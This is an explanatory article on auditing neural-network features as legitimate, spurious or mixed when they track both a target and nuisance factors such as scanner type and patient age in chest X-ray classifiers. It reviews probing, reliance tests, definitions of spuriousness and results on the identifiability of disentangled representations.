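# Classifying learned features as legitimate or spurious when they are mixed with nuisance factors

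## Features, nuisance factors and what an audit asks

A neural network classifier converts an input, such as an image, into long lists of numbers and computes its answer from them. Auditing a classifier from the inside means finding out what those numbers vary with. Some vary with the thing the classifier is supposed to detect, and others with something that only accompanied it in the data, such as the make of the machine that took the picture. Auditors usually label each number "legitimate" or "spurious", then keep the network, retrain it or remove part of it. Neither label fits the many numbers that vary with both things.

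### A chest X-ray classifier as the running case

Suppose a network receives a chest X-ray and outputs the probability of pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The target, T, is the property the task is about, which here is whether fluid is present. The outcome label, Y, is the answer recorded in the dataset. T and Y can disagree because large X-ray collections often take their labels from software that searches radiologists' written reports, and this software makes errors.

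Scanner type is the nuisance factor, N, meaning a property distinct from the target that may correlate with it in the data. The make of the scanner does not affect whether a patient has fluid in the chest, but it leaves traces on the image. The radiology resident who advised on *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) named the scanner as the main source of variety among images, since images from different manufacturers' machines differ in texture. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a cruder trace, a facility code that scanner software stamps in the corner of every image. Hospital routine can make such traces correlate with a disease. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays* raises the possibility that one machine stands in a dedicated COVID-19 ward, in which case recognising the machine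 is enough to infer the diagnosis.

Patient age is harder to classify. Effusions are more common in older patients, and a doctor may reasonably take that into account. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) treat the influence of such an attribute on a model as the sum of a biological part, which is potentially causal and can improve performance, and a shortcut part, which may do harm. So age stays in the running case as a partly relevant factor.

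### Activations and the features read from them

As the network processes the X-ray, each layer outputs a list of numbers called its activations. Each entry in the list is a neuron. The second-to-last layer of DenseNet-121, a common network in chest X-ray research, has 1,024 neurons. The last layer multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results to get a prediction, as Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) explain in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*. An auditor can form other weighted sums of the same neurons. Each choice of weights defines a direction in activation space, and the sum measures how far a given film lies along that direction. A "feature" here is any single number that an auditor reads from the activations as one of the following: a neuron, a position along a direction, or a unit of a sparse autoencoder.

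A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property from a network's activations. To probe for scanner type, for example, a researcher freezes the network, records its activations on films from known scanner types, and fits the probe to tell the scanners apart. To find a concept activation vector (CAV), the researcher similarly fits a linear classifier to separate activations on examples that show a human-named concept from activations on examples that lack it, then uses the resulting direction to represent the concept.

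Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no concept labels. An SAE is a second network that learns to express each list of a model's activations as a combination of a few units from a large dictionary, in the hope that each unit corresponds to one recognisable thing. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, recovered up to 87.8% of a medical image model's downstream performance from ten units. Having so few units makes a network easier to inspect, but it doesn't guarantee that they mean what their names suggest. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn that many extracted features may be illusory or play no causal role.

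### Decodability, response and reliance

An auditor who asks whether the network "knows about" the scanner may be asking whether a probe can predict the scanner from a layer, whether a particular feature changes with the scanner, or whether the network's output depends on the scanner. Auditors often show that one of these is true but report a different one.

Decodability is how well a probe can predict a property from a network's activations, whether or not the network uses that property. The scanner used tends to be almost perfectly decodable. In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026), a study of blood cell images, probes distinguished four scanners with scores between 0.990 and 1.000 for all eleven networks, where guessing would score 0.25. These scores were almost unrelated to how well each network generalized to new datasets (rank correlation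 of about −0.09).

A result from Glocker and colleagues shows why a successful probe is weak evidence about what a network has learned. They measured probes by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes on a disease classifier recovered patients' self-reported race with an AUC of 0.78 to 0.80. Probes on a network trained only on everyday photographs did about as well, and probes on a network with random weights still reached 0.67 to 0.75. Neither of those two networks had learned anything about X-rays, let alone how to diagnose by race, so the probes were extracting information that was already in the images.

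A probe's failure to recover a feature is also weak evidence that the network doesn't use it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image networks that count objects. Probes recovered little about the count from middle-layer activations, yet swapping those activations between images flipped the prediction. In the final layer, probes decoded the count easily, but swapping activations had no effect.

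An individual feature responds to the scanner if its value shifts with the scanner among patients with the same disease status. A layer can make the scanner decodable even when no single neuron stands out, because the information is spread across many neurons. In *DDxBasis*, Huang, McKay and Durr (2026) added a green dot to skin images in training, mostly to images of melanomas. Their network spread the dot over 12 of its 144 learned units. After they regrouped the units into six axes, one end of one axis carried 74% to 83% of the dot's contribution to the melanoma score. Whether an audit finds a feature that responds therefore depends on which features the auditor examines.

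Reliance is how much the output changes when the information about a property changes. A model can respond to a property without relying on it, as Huang and colleagues' chest X-ray model shows. One axis tracked view position, that is, whether the beam passed through the patient from back to front or from front to back, as is usual for films taken at the bedside. Another axis tracked rotation of the film. The model relied on view position, with an AUC of 0.88 when the view was the one expected from the diagnosis and 0.66 when it was not. Huang and colleagues found no reliance on rotation. The gap for view position is large, though some of it may come from harder cases, because the comparison sorts existing films without editing them and bedside patients are sicker.

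Ideally, researchers would test reliance by imaging the same patient on two scanners and comparing the outputs. Without such pairs, they erase the property from the activations instead. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, did this on 230,697 chest X-rays with six networks, 24 patient attributes and ten findings. For each attribute, they subtracted the part of the activations that a linear model could predict from that attribute, retrained a linear classifier for the finding, and recorded the loss of AUC. They also measured how decodable each attribute was before the subtraction.

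| Attribute | Decodability | Mean loss of AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | AUC 0.942 | under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | AUC 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | AUC 0.774 | 0.018 |
| Age | 55.5% of variance | 0.012 |

Sex was the easiest attribute to decode, but removing it barely reduced performance. Heart failure was harder to decode, and removing it reduced performance the most. The strength of the association between attribute and finding in the data accounted for about half of the variation in this loss, and decodability explained another 0.6 percentage points. Age was both decodable and useful because age-related changes, such as an enlarged heart, are visible on the film.

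These losses measure reliance imperfectly. Kim and colleagues retrained the classifier after each removal, so correlated information could replace what was removed. The removal was also linear, and a small nonlinear network could still recover sex from what remained, with an AUC of 0.97. A loss near zero means that a linear classifier can do without the attribute's linear signal, but it does not prove that no network would use the attribute.

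An auditor also cannot solve the problem by picking out the features that a probe weights most heavily. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke down a true/false probe on a language model into SAE features and found that the features best aligned with the probe were not necessarily the ones that drove the model's behaviour. They could distinguish the aligned features from the ones that drove behaviour only by switching features off.

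### Correlation in the world, in training data and in the audit set

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) separates correlations that exist in the world from correlations that sampling creates. Waterbirds really do appear in front of water more often than landbirds do. A photographer's signature that happens to be on all the waterbird pictures is an accident of collection. In the running case, age and effusion go together in the world, while scanner and effusion go together, if at all, because of who gets X-rayed where. ("Spurious" itself has competing meanings, from "not causal" in Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, to "irrelevant to the task as intended".)

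Sampling can make scanner type correlate strongly with one diagnosis and barely with another. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) break down a Spanish hospital's collection by scanner maker. The training films divide almost evenly between Philips and Imaging Dynamics. Of the 248 training films with pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), 219, or 88%, came from Philips machines, compared with 51% of those with an enlarged heart. Recognising the scanner could therefore help a network detect pneumothorax, but would hardly help it detect enlarged hearts.

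Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, showed how a difference in pneumonia rates between hospitals can affect a network's performance. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of films at one hospital and 1.2% at another. Ranking films by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled data. They then built training sets in which only the difference in pneumonia rates between the two hospitals varied. With a tenfold difference, the network did better on new films from the same two hospitals, but the gain did not carry over to a third hospital in Indiana.

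Brown and colleagues ran a comparable experiment with age and effusion. They removed patients from the training data so that those with effusion were on average 11.2 years older than those without, and made a second version with no age difference. They then compared networks from which age could be decoded about equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance differed by about 1.6% per decade of patient age after balanced training and by about 47% after biased training. Networks that encoded about the same amount of age could therefore be nearly fair or very unfair. This is hard to reconcile with *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, which treats the presence of age, race and sex in a disease model's activations as leading to unfair performance.

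The audit set, the annotated examples on which an audit runs, can change the audit's results considerably, though unlike the training data it does not affect the network. On one of their two datasets, Glocker and colleagues found that differences between racial groups in the error rates for "no finding" vanished when they resampled the test films to equalise race, age and disease rates, without changing the network. For pleural effusion, worse performance on Black patients remained. An audit set can also have too few relevant examples to support a conclusion. The test portion of the Spanish collection, for example, contains four pneumothorax films from Imaging Dynamics machines.

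### The mixture and the verdict

A mixed feature is one whose value responds to both the target and a nuisance factor. The simplest description is a sum:

z = aT + bN + noise

Here z is the feature's value on a given film. Let T be 1 if the patient has an effusion and 0 otherwise, and let N be 1 for one scanner and 0 for the other. The coefficient a is the average difference in z between patients with and without an effusion who were on the same scanner, and b is the average difference in z between the two scanners among patients with the same disease status. The noise term covers everything else, which is assumed to be unrelated to T and N. Real features may not fit this equation. For example, an effusion might change z more on one scanner than on the other, which a plain sum cannot represent.

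Neither a nor b is the same as a raw correlation. The difference in average z between two scanners equals b plus the product of a and the difference in their disease rates. With hospitals in place of scanners and the pneumonia rates above, a perfect pneumonia detector (a = 1, b = 0) would still average 0.33 higher at one hospital than at the other. Conversely, in the Spanish training data, a feature that tracked only the scanner (a = 0, b = 1) would average 0.39 higher on pneumothorax films than on the rest, and could be mistaken for a disease feature. For enlarged hearts the difference would be 0.02.

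The three questions can also have different answers within one small network. Suppose a layer has two features, T + N and T − N, and the output adds them. The scanner is perfectly decodable, since half the difference between the features is N. Both features respond to the scanner, but the output is 2T, which does not depend on it. If an auditor judged the first feature spurious and deleted it, the output would become T − N, which does depend on the scanner.

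An audit's verdict is one of a few classes (legitimate, spurious, mixed or undecided), while a and b can take any value. If a stays at 1 and b grows from 0 to 2, the feature starts as an effusion detector and ends up responding twice as strongly to the scanner as to the disease, but nothing in the network marks where it changes class. Adding the class "mixed" replaces one arbitrary boundary with two. The size of b also depends on the nuisance factor's units. This doesn't matter for a two-valued scanner variable, but for age, b is ten times larger per decade than per year in the same feature. Some of b is also medically justified for age, so two auditors could agree on every number in the equation and still disagree about the verdict.

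## What makes a feature legitimate or spurious

Whether a feature is legitimate or spurious depends on the property it tracks. Before an auditor can call a neuron spurious for responding to the scanner, someone has to decide whether a diagnosis should be allowed to depend on the scanner. Researchers have proposed several ways to decide this, which mostly give the same answer for scanners but different answers for properties like age.

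### The statistical definition

In statistics, a correlation between two variables is spurious if it does not come from one causing the other. It may be due to chance, or to a third variable that affects both. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of the moon, whose phase affects both tidal range and the brightness of the night, so the two correlate. The correlation is spurious because changing the tide would not change the light, but it is stable enough to predict the tides from the brightness fairly well.

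The usual test for causation is to change one variable and see whether the other changes. Moving a patient to another scanner does not change whether they have fluid in the chest (an effusion), so the correlation between scanner and effusion is spurious. Ageing raises the risk of heart failure and other diseases that cause effusions, so the correlation between age and effusion is at least partly causal.

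Fluid causes a shadow on the film, not the reverse, so a definition that accepted only causes of the target would make the shadow spurious. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon et al., 2023), a benchmark of dog pictures with misleading backgrounds, avoids this by calling a property spurious only if it has no causal link to the class in either direction and the classifier treats it as a sign of the class. The same background can therefore be spurious for one network and not for another.

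Machine-learning researchers can rarely run the test for causation because their training data is a fixed sample. They would have to infer causes from correlations, which Bell and Wang describe as exceptionally difficult. Standard training does not separate causal from non-causal correlations, and networks trained without this distinction have kept succeeding. A few papers do use a causal definition. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026), on memory in AI agents, represents causes as arrows between variables and counts an association as spurious if no arrow accounts for it.

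### Four frames in the machine-learning literature

To find out what researchers use instead, Bell and Wang searched for papers containing "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" or "shortcut" and retrieved 713. They screened a random 200, kept the 49 that were relevant, and added 16 frequently cited works from the bibliographies. They each read these 65 papers independently and agreed on a set of categories, which they then applied to the rest of the 713. Of the 287 papers in the final sample, only 12 (4%) used a causal definition. The search terms may have lowered this number because they left out "confounder", which researchers who work on causation often use for the same problem.

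The other papers justified the word "spurious" in one or more of four ways, which Bell and Wang call frames. Applied to the running case, the frames give different verdicts:

| Frame | Share of papers | Scanner type | Patient age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisability: the correlation should hold on unseen data | 44% | Legitimate at the training hospitals, spurious elsewhere | Legitimate where effusion patients are older to a similar degree |
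| Relevance: the correlation should matter to the task | 36% | Spurious | Depends on how the task is worded |
| Harmfulness: the correlation should not do social or ethical harm | 28% | Spurious if patients at some hospitals get worse diagnoses | Spurious if the network misses effusions in young patients |
| Human-likeness: a person doing the task would use the correlation | 18% | Spurious | Legitimate |

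Scanner type counts as legitimate only under the generalisability criterion. Like the hospital difference in Zech and colleagues' pneumonia data, it can help at the training hospitals and nowhere else, so whether it generalises depends on where the network will be used. Bell and Wang point out that someone can always construct a dataset where a given correlation fails, and that researchers rarely say which datasets they have in mind.

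The size of the correlation with age matters as well as its existence. In the chest X-ray collection that Brown and colleagues used, patients with an effusion were on average 51.3 years old and those without were 48.2. A network trained on data where the gap is 11 years would learn a correlation that has the right direction for this collection but is too strong.

Deciding which features are relevant requires a precise statement of the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* has people name the properties relevant to a task, and defines a correlation between any other property and the target as spurious, even if it is perfect. In the same set of bird pictures, the water in the background is spurious if the task is to classify the birds by their bodies, but relevant if the task is to classify them by habitat, in which case their bodies are spurious. Similarly, a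 patient's age is irrelevant to whether fluid is visible on a film, but relevant to how likely the patient is to have an effusion.

Under the human-likeness criterion, age is clearly legitimate, since doctors take it into account. But doctors are not an obvious standard for a network that is supposed to outperform them. Bell and Wang also note that people differ in how they see, so there may be no single answer to what a human would use.

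A feature can cause harm even when its correlation with the label is real. Bell and Wang give the example of a filter for abusive comments. Minority groups attract a lot of online abuse, but a filter that learns this will also remove harmless comments that mention them. An age feature could similarly lead a network to miss effusions in young patients. Brown and colleagues also consider accuracy, and call a network's use of age a shortcut if it affects fairness without considerably improving performance. The user decides how much improvement is considerable, so two hospitals could reach different verdicts on the same network.

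Unequal performance alone, however, does not show that a particular feature caused it. Brown and colleagues also studied a skin-disease network that was much less sensitive to acne in older patients. When they varied how much age the network encoded, fairness did not change systematically, even though the original network encoded age strongly and acne patients in the training data were on average 18.6 years younger than the others.

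### Necessity and sufficiency

The frames give reasons for judging a feature legitimate or spurious, but no way to measure it. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) proposes two quantities that an auditor could in principle estimate. The paper deals with text, where "feature" usually means a word or pattern in the input (called a "cue" below) rather than a number inside a network.

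Let X be a cue, C the rest of the text, and Y the label. Y(X = x) is the label that the text would have if someone set the cue to x and left the rest alone. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that a text with the cue and the label would lose the label if the cue were replaced:

PN = P( Y(X ≠ x) ≠ y | X = x, C = c, Y = y )

The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that a text with neither the cue nor the label would gain the label if the cue were put in:

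PS = P( Y(X = x) = y | X ≠ x, C = c, Y ≠ y )

Both values depend on the context c, so Joshi and colleagues average over contexts to get one PN and one PS for each cue-label pair.

In the review "Spielberg's new film is brilliant", replacing the director's name leaves the review positive, and adding the name to a negative review does not make it positive. The name's probability of necessity (PN) and probability of sufficiency (PS) are therefore both about zero. This makes the name a spurious feature that a network should not use, even if famous directors get better reviews in the training data.

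Joshi and colleagues discuss the word "not" in natural language inference, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. If a text states that a sum compounds over time, "the differential will not grow" contradicts it. Removing "not" removes the contradiction, so the probability of necessity (PN) is high. But adding "not" to an arbitrary sentence often fails to produce a contradiction, so the probability of sufficiency (PS) is low. In film reviews, likewise, "not" can reverse the sentiment but doesn't determine it alone. In both tasks, a network should use "not" only in combination with other words.

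To estimate PN, they had a language model replace cues in 20 randomly sampled examples and then relabelled the results themselves. PN was 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap between the two sentences, and 0 for a punctuation mark they had planted in the data. Twenty examples are too few to rank negation above overlap, but enough to separate both from punctuation. Balancing the data or deleting a cue has different effects on the two kinds of cue.

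Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a cue as 1 − PS, where PS is the probability of sufficiency, so a cue is free of spuriousness only if adding it produces the label in every context. Almost nothing in language meets this standard. Even "the movie is brilliant" fails after "nobody in the cinema thought that". They concede that the definition may be too strict and suggest treating a cue as non-spurious if its PS is high, which requires choosing a threshold. The score also fails to separate their own two examples, the director's name and "not", because both have low PS, though the probability of necessity (PN) does distinguish them.

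The formulas need adapting for X-rays because they assume that the input determines the label, as it does when an annotator labels a text. Erasing the shadow of fluid from a film would change a radiologist's reading, so the shadow has a high PN for a label based on that reading. But erasing it would not remove the fluid from the patient's chest, so its PN for the target itself is zero. The PN of age depends on what the auditor holds fixed. It is zero if everything else about the patient, including the fluid, stays the same when the age changes, and above zero if the patient's heart may become healthier as the age goes down.

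### Is every simple correlation spurious?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take a stricter view. They argue that in language understanding, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. They call a task a competency problem if no word carries information about the label by itself. With two labels, this means:

p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every word xᵢ

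They argue that meaning comes from how words combine. "Amazing" appears mostly in positive film reviews, but a competent reader knows it can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, and would not judge a review by that word alone. They grant that a system should use the word if the only goal is to classify reviews accurately. They object to its use when researchers want to know whether a machine understands language.

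They also model how such correlations get into data. Suppose someone draws examples from a balanced pool but discards negative examples containing "amazing" with probability r. Of the remaining examples with "amazing", a share of 1/(2 − r) are positive, which is two-thirds when r is 0.5. Collecting more data in the same way does not correct this imbalance, but makes it easier to detect. With two labels and a cut-off of five standard errors, a word that occurs 100 times is flagged only if it appears with one label at least 75% of the time. For a word that occurs 10,000 times, the threshold is 52.5%.

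Gardner and colleagues ran a test of this kind on SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference, and it flagged many words, including "for" and "there". They then gave a trained network single words as input. The 50 most imbalanced words for each label raised the predicted probability of that label by 8 to 15 percentage points compared with the 50 least imbalanced. The network had picked up the correlations, but one-word inputs are unnatural, and the effect could differ in full sentences.

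In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) replied with an artificial grammar in which the causes are known. Each sentence has a subject, a verb and an adjective, such as "the pizza was delicious" or "the sushi wasn't delicious". The sentiment depends only on the verb and the adjective.

Whether a feature correlates with the label doesn't determine whether changing it would change the label. Suppose the reviewers like pizza, so 80% of sentences about pizza are positive. The word "pizza" then predicts the sentiment, but replacing it with "sushi" would never change a label. Now suppose instead that food and sentiment are unrelated, and that half of the positive sentences and half of the negative ones contain a negation. No single word predicts the label, so the data meet Gardner and colleagues' standard, but changing "was" to "wasn't" still reverses the label every time.

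The grammar also shows that real data could rarely meet the standard. If positive and negative sentences are equally common and one in ten of each contains a negation, 90% of the sentences with "delicious" are positive. This happens even in data collected without bias, because people negate less often than they state things plainly. Eisenstein recommends worrying about correlations like the one with "pizza", where the cue predicts the label but does not affect it. The foods people praise can easily change from one place to another, while the meaning of "delicious" is much more stable. Telling the two kinds of correlation apart takes knowledge of the subject, and Eisenstein argues that any meaningful definition of spuriousness needs that knowledge.

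Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) object in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that Gardner and colleagues' argument applies to combinations of words as well as single words. In a training set where "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative, each word appears equally often with both labels. A network could still memorise the four pairs and then get "not very good" wrong. Preventing this would require balancing pairs of words too, and then longer combinations. Once every combination up to the length of the longest text is balanced, the text no longer predicts the label, so a model has nothing to learn. Balancing would also remove useful default assumptions, such as that people are happy to receive a gift.

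Much of this disagreement comes from different aims. Gardner and colleagues want a test that a machine can pass only by understanding language, while Eisenstein wants predictions that hold up in new settings. An auditor of a medical classifier shares Eisenstein's aim. Gardner and colleagues limit their claim to language. The claim would make little sense for X-rays, because a feature that detected effusions perfectly would also predict the label perfectly.

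A statistical criterion can still serve as a first filter, as it does in *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026). *UNMASK* has a language model propose patterns in a text dataset and keeps those that predict a label. It then edits texts to remove each pattern while preserving the meaning, and checks whether a classifier's prediction changes. Of ten patterns in natural language inference data, nine affected a classifier based on the language model BERT and six affected one based on its successor RoBERTa. One pattern with an odds ratio of 10 affected neither, so even a strong correlation in the data did not guarantee that a classifier used the pattern.

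Ravuru and Srivastava could test 13 sentiment words in two collections of film reviews. None had a significant effect on BERT, although the words predicted the labels well. They explain that sentiment words correlate with the label because these words are what the task measures. Their test cannot fully establish this, because an edit that removes "brilliant" but keeps the review positive will often add another positive word. A network that only counted positive words could therefore also pass the test.

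### What an auditor must fix before testing

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, write down what it would mean for a network to ignore a nuisance factor completely:

f(X(n)) = f(X(n′)) for all values n and n′

Here f is the network's output, and X(n) is the input that would have occurred if the nuisance factor had been n. For the scanner, the condition means that a patient should get the same prediction on either machine, which is reasonable. For age, it would prevent the network from using any sign on the film that ageing affects, including signs of heart disease. Veitch and colleagues leave the analyst to judge which dependencies are spurious for each use.

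Whether a feature is legitimate depends on the task and on how the output will be used. Age could be a legitimate feature for estimating the chance that a patient has an effusion but a spurious one for finding fluid on the film, even if both tasks use the same images and labels. If a doctor will combine the network's score with the patient's age, and the network has already used age, then age will be counted twice.

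The auditor must also specify the deployment setting (the hospitals, scanners and patient mix), because generalisability has no definite meaning without it. A scanner feature that helps at the two training hospitals may stop helping when one of them replaces its machines.

Finally, the auditor must decide which causal paths the network may use. Veitch and colleagues give the example of predicting how many readers will find a product review helpful. Enthusiastic reviewers may write longer and more detailed reviews, which really are more helpful. Enthusiasm may also correlate with helpfulness only because book buyers are more cheerful and vote more generously. An analyst could allow the first path but not the second. The paths also determine which statistical independence test is appropriate.

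In the running case, age can be linked to effusion through heart failure, which shows on the film as an enlarged heart. It can also be linked through how patients were selected into the dataset, for example if one hospital sent older and sicker patients to a particular machine. An auditor might permit the link through heart failure and forbid the one through selection, but the coefficient b does not distinguish between them. To separate the part that runs through heart size, the auditor would have to compare patients of different ages whose hearts are the same size. If the audit set does not record heart size, the auditor may have to mark an age feature "undecided".

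## When features can be disentangled at all

If an auditor could rewrite a network's activations as features that each respond to only one property, no feature would need the verdict "mixed". Researchers call such features disentangled, and they call the properties, such as fluid, scanner type and age, factors of variation. Someone who knows that a layer's two features are T + N and T − N can recover T and N by adding and subtracting them. An auditor who doesn't know how the features combine T and N has to infer it from data, and unlabelled data alone are not enough to determine it.

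### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved this for data that arise in two steps: nature draws the factors independently of each other, then turns them into an image. Suppose there are at least two factors, with the joint density p(z) = p(z₁)p(z₂)…p(z_d). Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f such that

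f(z) has the same distribution as z, and ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j (almost everywhere)

The second condition means that every new factor depends on every old one.

Two Gaussian factors show how this can happen. Let T be the amount of fluid and N a continuous property of the scanner, such as blur. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and they are independent. Define two mixtures:

U = (T + N)/√2 and V = (T − N)/√2

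U and V each have variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so U and V have the same joint distribution as T and N. Rotating the T and N axes by 45 degrees and flipping one of them gives U and V, and almost any other angle would also give independent mixtures.

Suppose a program generates films from T and N. A second program could draw U and V instead, compute T = (U + V)/√2 and N = (U − V)/√2, and then generate the same films in the same proportions. A method that learns from films alone would therefore return the same features in both cases, and in at least one case those features would be mixtures. Doctors would call T a real property of the patient and U an artificial one, but they know this from medicine, not from the distribution of films. Collecting more films doesn't help, since *A Commentary on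 the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that the theorem holds even with infinite data.

The general proof converts other distributions into Gaussians. Each factor passes through its own cumulative distribution function, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1, and then through the inverse of the normal distribution function, which makes it a standard Gaussian. A rotation mixes the Gaussians, and reversing the first two steps returns the mixtures to the original scale. For example, two uniform factors with values 0.9 and 0.5 become 1.28 and 0 as Gaussians. The mixing formula above turns these into 0.91 and 0.91, which become 0.82 and 0.82 on the original scale.

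The theorem is about arbitrary data. Locatello and colleagues allow that real images may have some structure that certain networks happen to detect. The proof also assumes that the factors have a probability density, so it applies to the amount of fluid but not to a yes/no diagnosis.

To test methods in practice, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, covering six variants and seven datasets of simple images with known factors. These networks compress each image into a few numbers and rebuild the image from them, while a penalty pushes the numbers towards a simple distribution in which they are independent. The choice of variant explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Variant and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. Some runs disentangled the factors well, but the researchers found no reliable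 way to identify them without labels. An auditor who receives a supposedly disentangled network therefore needs labels to check it.

### What correlation adds

A disentangled solution fits the data as well as entangled ones when the true factors are independent, but worse when they are correlated. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of foot length and height. A standard variational autoencoder assumes that its internal numbers are independent. If one number stood for foot length and another for height, the model would generate many short people with large feet, who are rare in the data. It fits better if one number stands for overall size and the other for unusual proportions. Träuble and colleagues proved that when the model's numbers are independent and the true factors are not, the model can match the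 data perfectly only if its features are entangled.

Suppose T and N are jointly Gaussian with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Then T + N has variance 3.6, T − N has variance 0.4, and their covariance is zero. After rescaling, the sum and difference are independent standard Gaussians, as the model assumes, so they fit perfectly. T and a rescaled N − 0.8T fit perfectly too. A best-fitting model can therefore have T or N as a feature, but not both, because they are correlated and the model's features must be independent.

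Träuble and colleagues tested this by correlating one pair of factors in datasets of simple images and scoring how hard each pair of factors was to separate. In images of 3D shapes where object size and viewing angle were strongly correlated, that pair scored 0.38, compared with a median of 0.09 for the other pairs and 0.08 for the same pair without the correlation. The effect was much smaller in two other datasets, where the correlated pair's score rose from 0.11 to 0.17 and from 0.16 to 0.20.

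One of the entangled models could still reconstruct combinations of size and angle that never occurred in training. When Träuble and colleagues plotted its two mixed features against each other, size and angle formed a regular grid, tilted relative to the feature axes. The model had kept the information about both factors but mixed them in each feature, which a later correction can fix.

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in *From Isolation to Entanglement* that no method can separate two completely correlated concepts without further assumptions, though a couple of examples in which the concepts differ make separation possible in theory.

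### Extra information that restores identifiability

Factors are identifiable if a method with enough data must recover them up to harmless changes, such as in order, sign or unit. Several kinds of extra information can make factors identifiable. Most of the proofs concern networks trained from scratch. To apply them to a network that is already trained, an auditor can treat one layer's activations as the data and train a second, smaller network on them, provided that layer still encodes the factors.

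| Extra information | What it guarantees | Can the auditor of a chest X-ray network get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for T and N on some films | No general proof, but good results in tests | Yes, by annotating films |
| Pairs of films that differ in few factors | Each factor, up to order and a one-to-one rescaling | Rarely for scanners, easily for marks that can be edited in |
| Pairs that always share the same content | The content as a block | Yes, for anything that image editing can change |
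| Films from several environments | Each factor, up to order and a one-to-one rescaling | Yes, but the required independence rarely holds |
| Interventions on the factors | Each factor if the interventions are perfect, small groups of factors if not | For scanners in principle, but not for age or disease |

Träuble and colleagues corrected their trained models with a few labelled images. They found the two features that carried the correlated factors, fitted a linear regression from these features to the factors, and replaced the features with the predictions. With 100 labels, the score for size and angle fell from 0.38 to 0.17, and with 10,000 it fell only to 0.15. The linear correction failed when the correlation was spread over more than two features, or when a factor had no natural order, like colour. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) reports no known identifiability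 proof for methods that use a few labels, so the evidence for them is experimental.

A pair of images that differ in only one factor rules out the rotation. If the same patient is X-rayed on two machines whose N differs by 1, T stays the same, while U and V both change by 0.71. A method that explains each pair with as few changed features as possible will therefore select T and N. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) develops this idea for pairs that share some unknown factors. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) explains that researchers need to know only how many factors changed, not which ones. When Träuble and colleagues trained models on such pairs, the models often reached perfect disentanglement scores despite the correlation.

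What can be guaranteed also depends on which pairs of examples are available. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019) finds that training on pairs that share a factor guarantees that the factor stays fixed when its feature does. Training on pairs that differ only in that factor guarantees that changing the feature changes no other factor.

**Content and style.** Often only the nuisance factor can be varied. An auditor can blur a film or change its contrast, but cannot add fluid to a patient. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, studied this case. They split the factors into content c, which is the same in both images of a pair, and style s, which may change. If a network learns to give both images the same features while keeping those features as varied as possible, the features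 become

ĉ = h(c), where h is some invertible function

The features then hold all of the content and none of the style that varied independently of it. The result allows style to depend on content, so the two can be correlated. This is useful for scanner effects, but the function h can mix the content factors. Fluid, heart size and age would all be in one block, and a single feature could still respond to all of them. Anything the edits never change also counts as content, so if no edit touches the facility code in the corner of the film, the code stays in the block with the disease.

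**Environments.** *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) proved identifiability when each example comes with an additional variable, such as the time or place of recording. The method trains a network to tell real pairs of example and variable from pairs in which the variable has been shuffled.

To see why this helps, suppose N has variance 1 at one hospital and 4 at another, while T has variance 1 at both. The mixtures U and V are independent at the first hospital but have covariance (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5 at the second. Only T and N are independent at both hospitals. If the variances of T and N had risen by the same proportion, U and V would have stayed independent, so the environments must differ in sufficiently varied ways.

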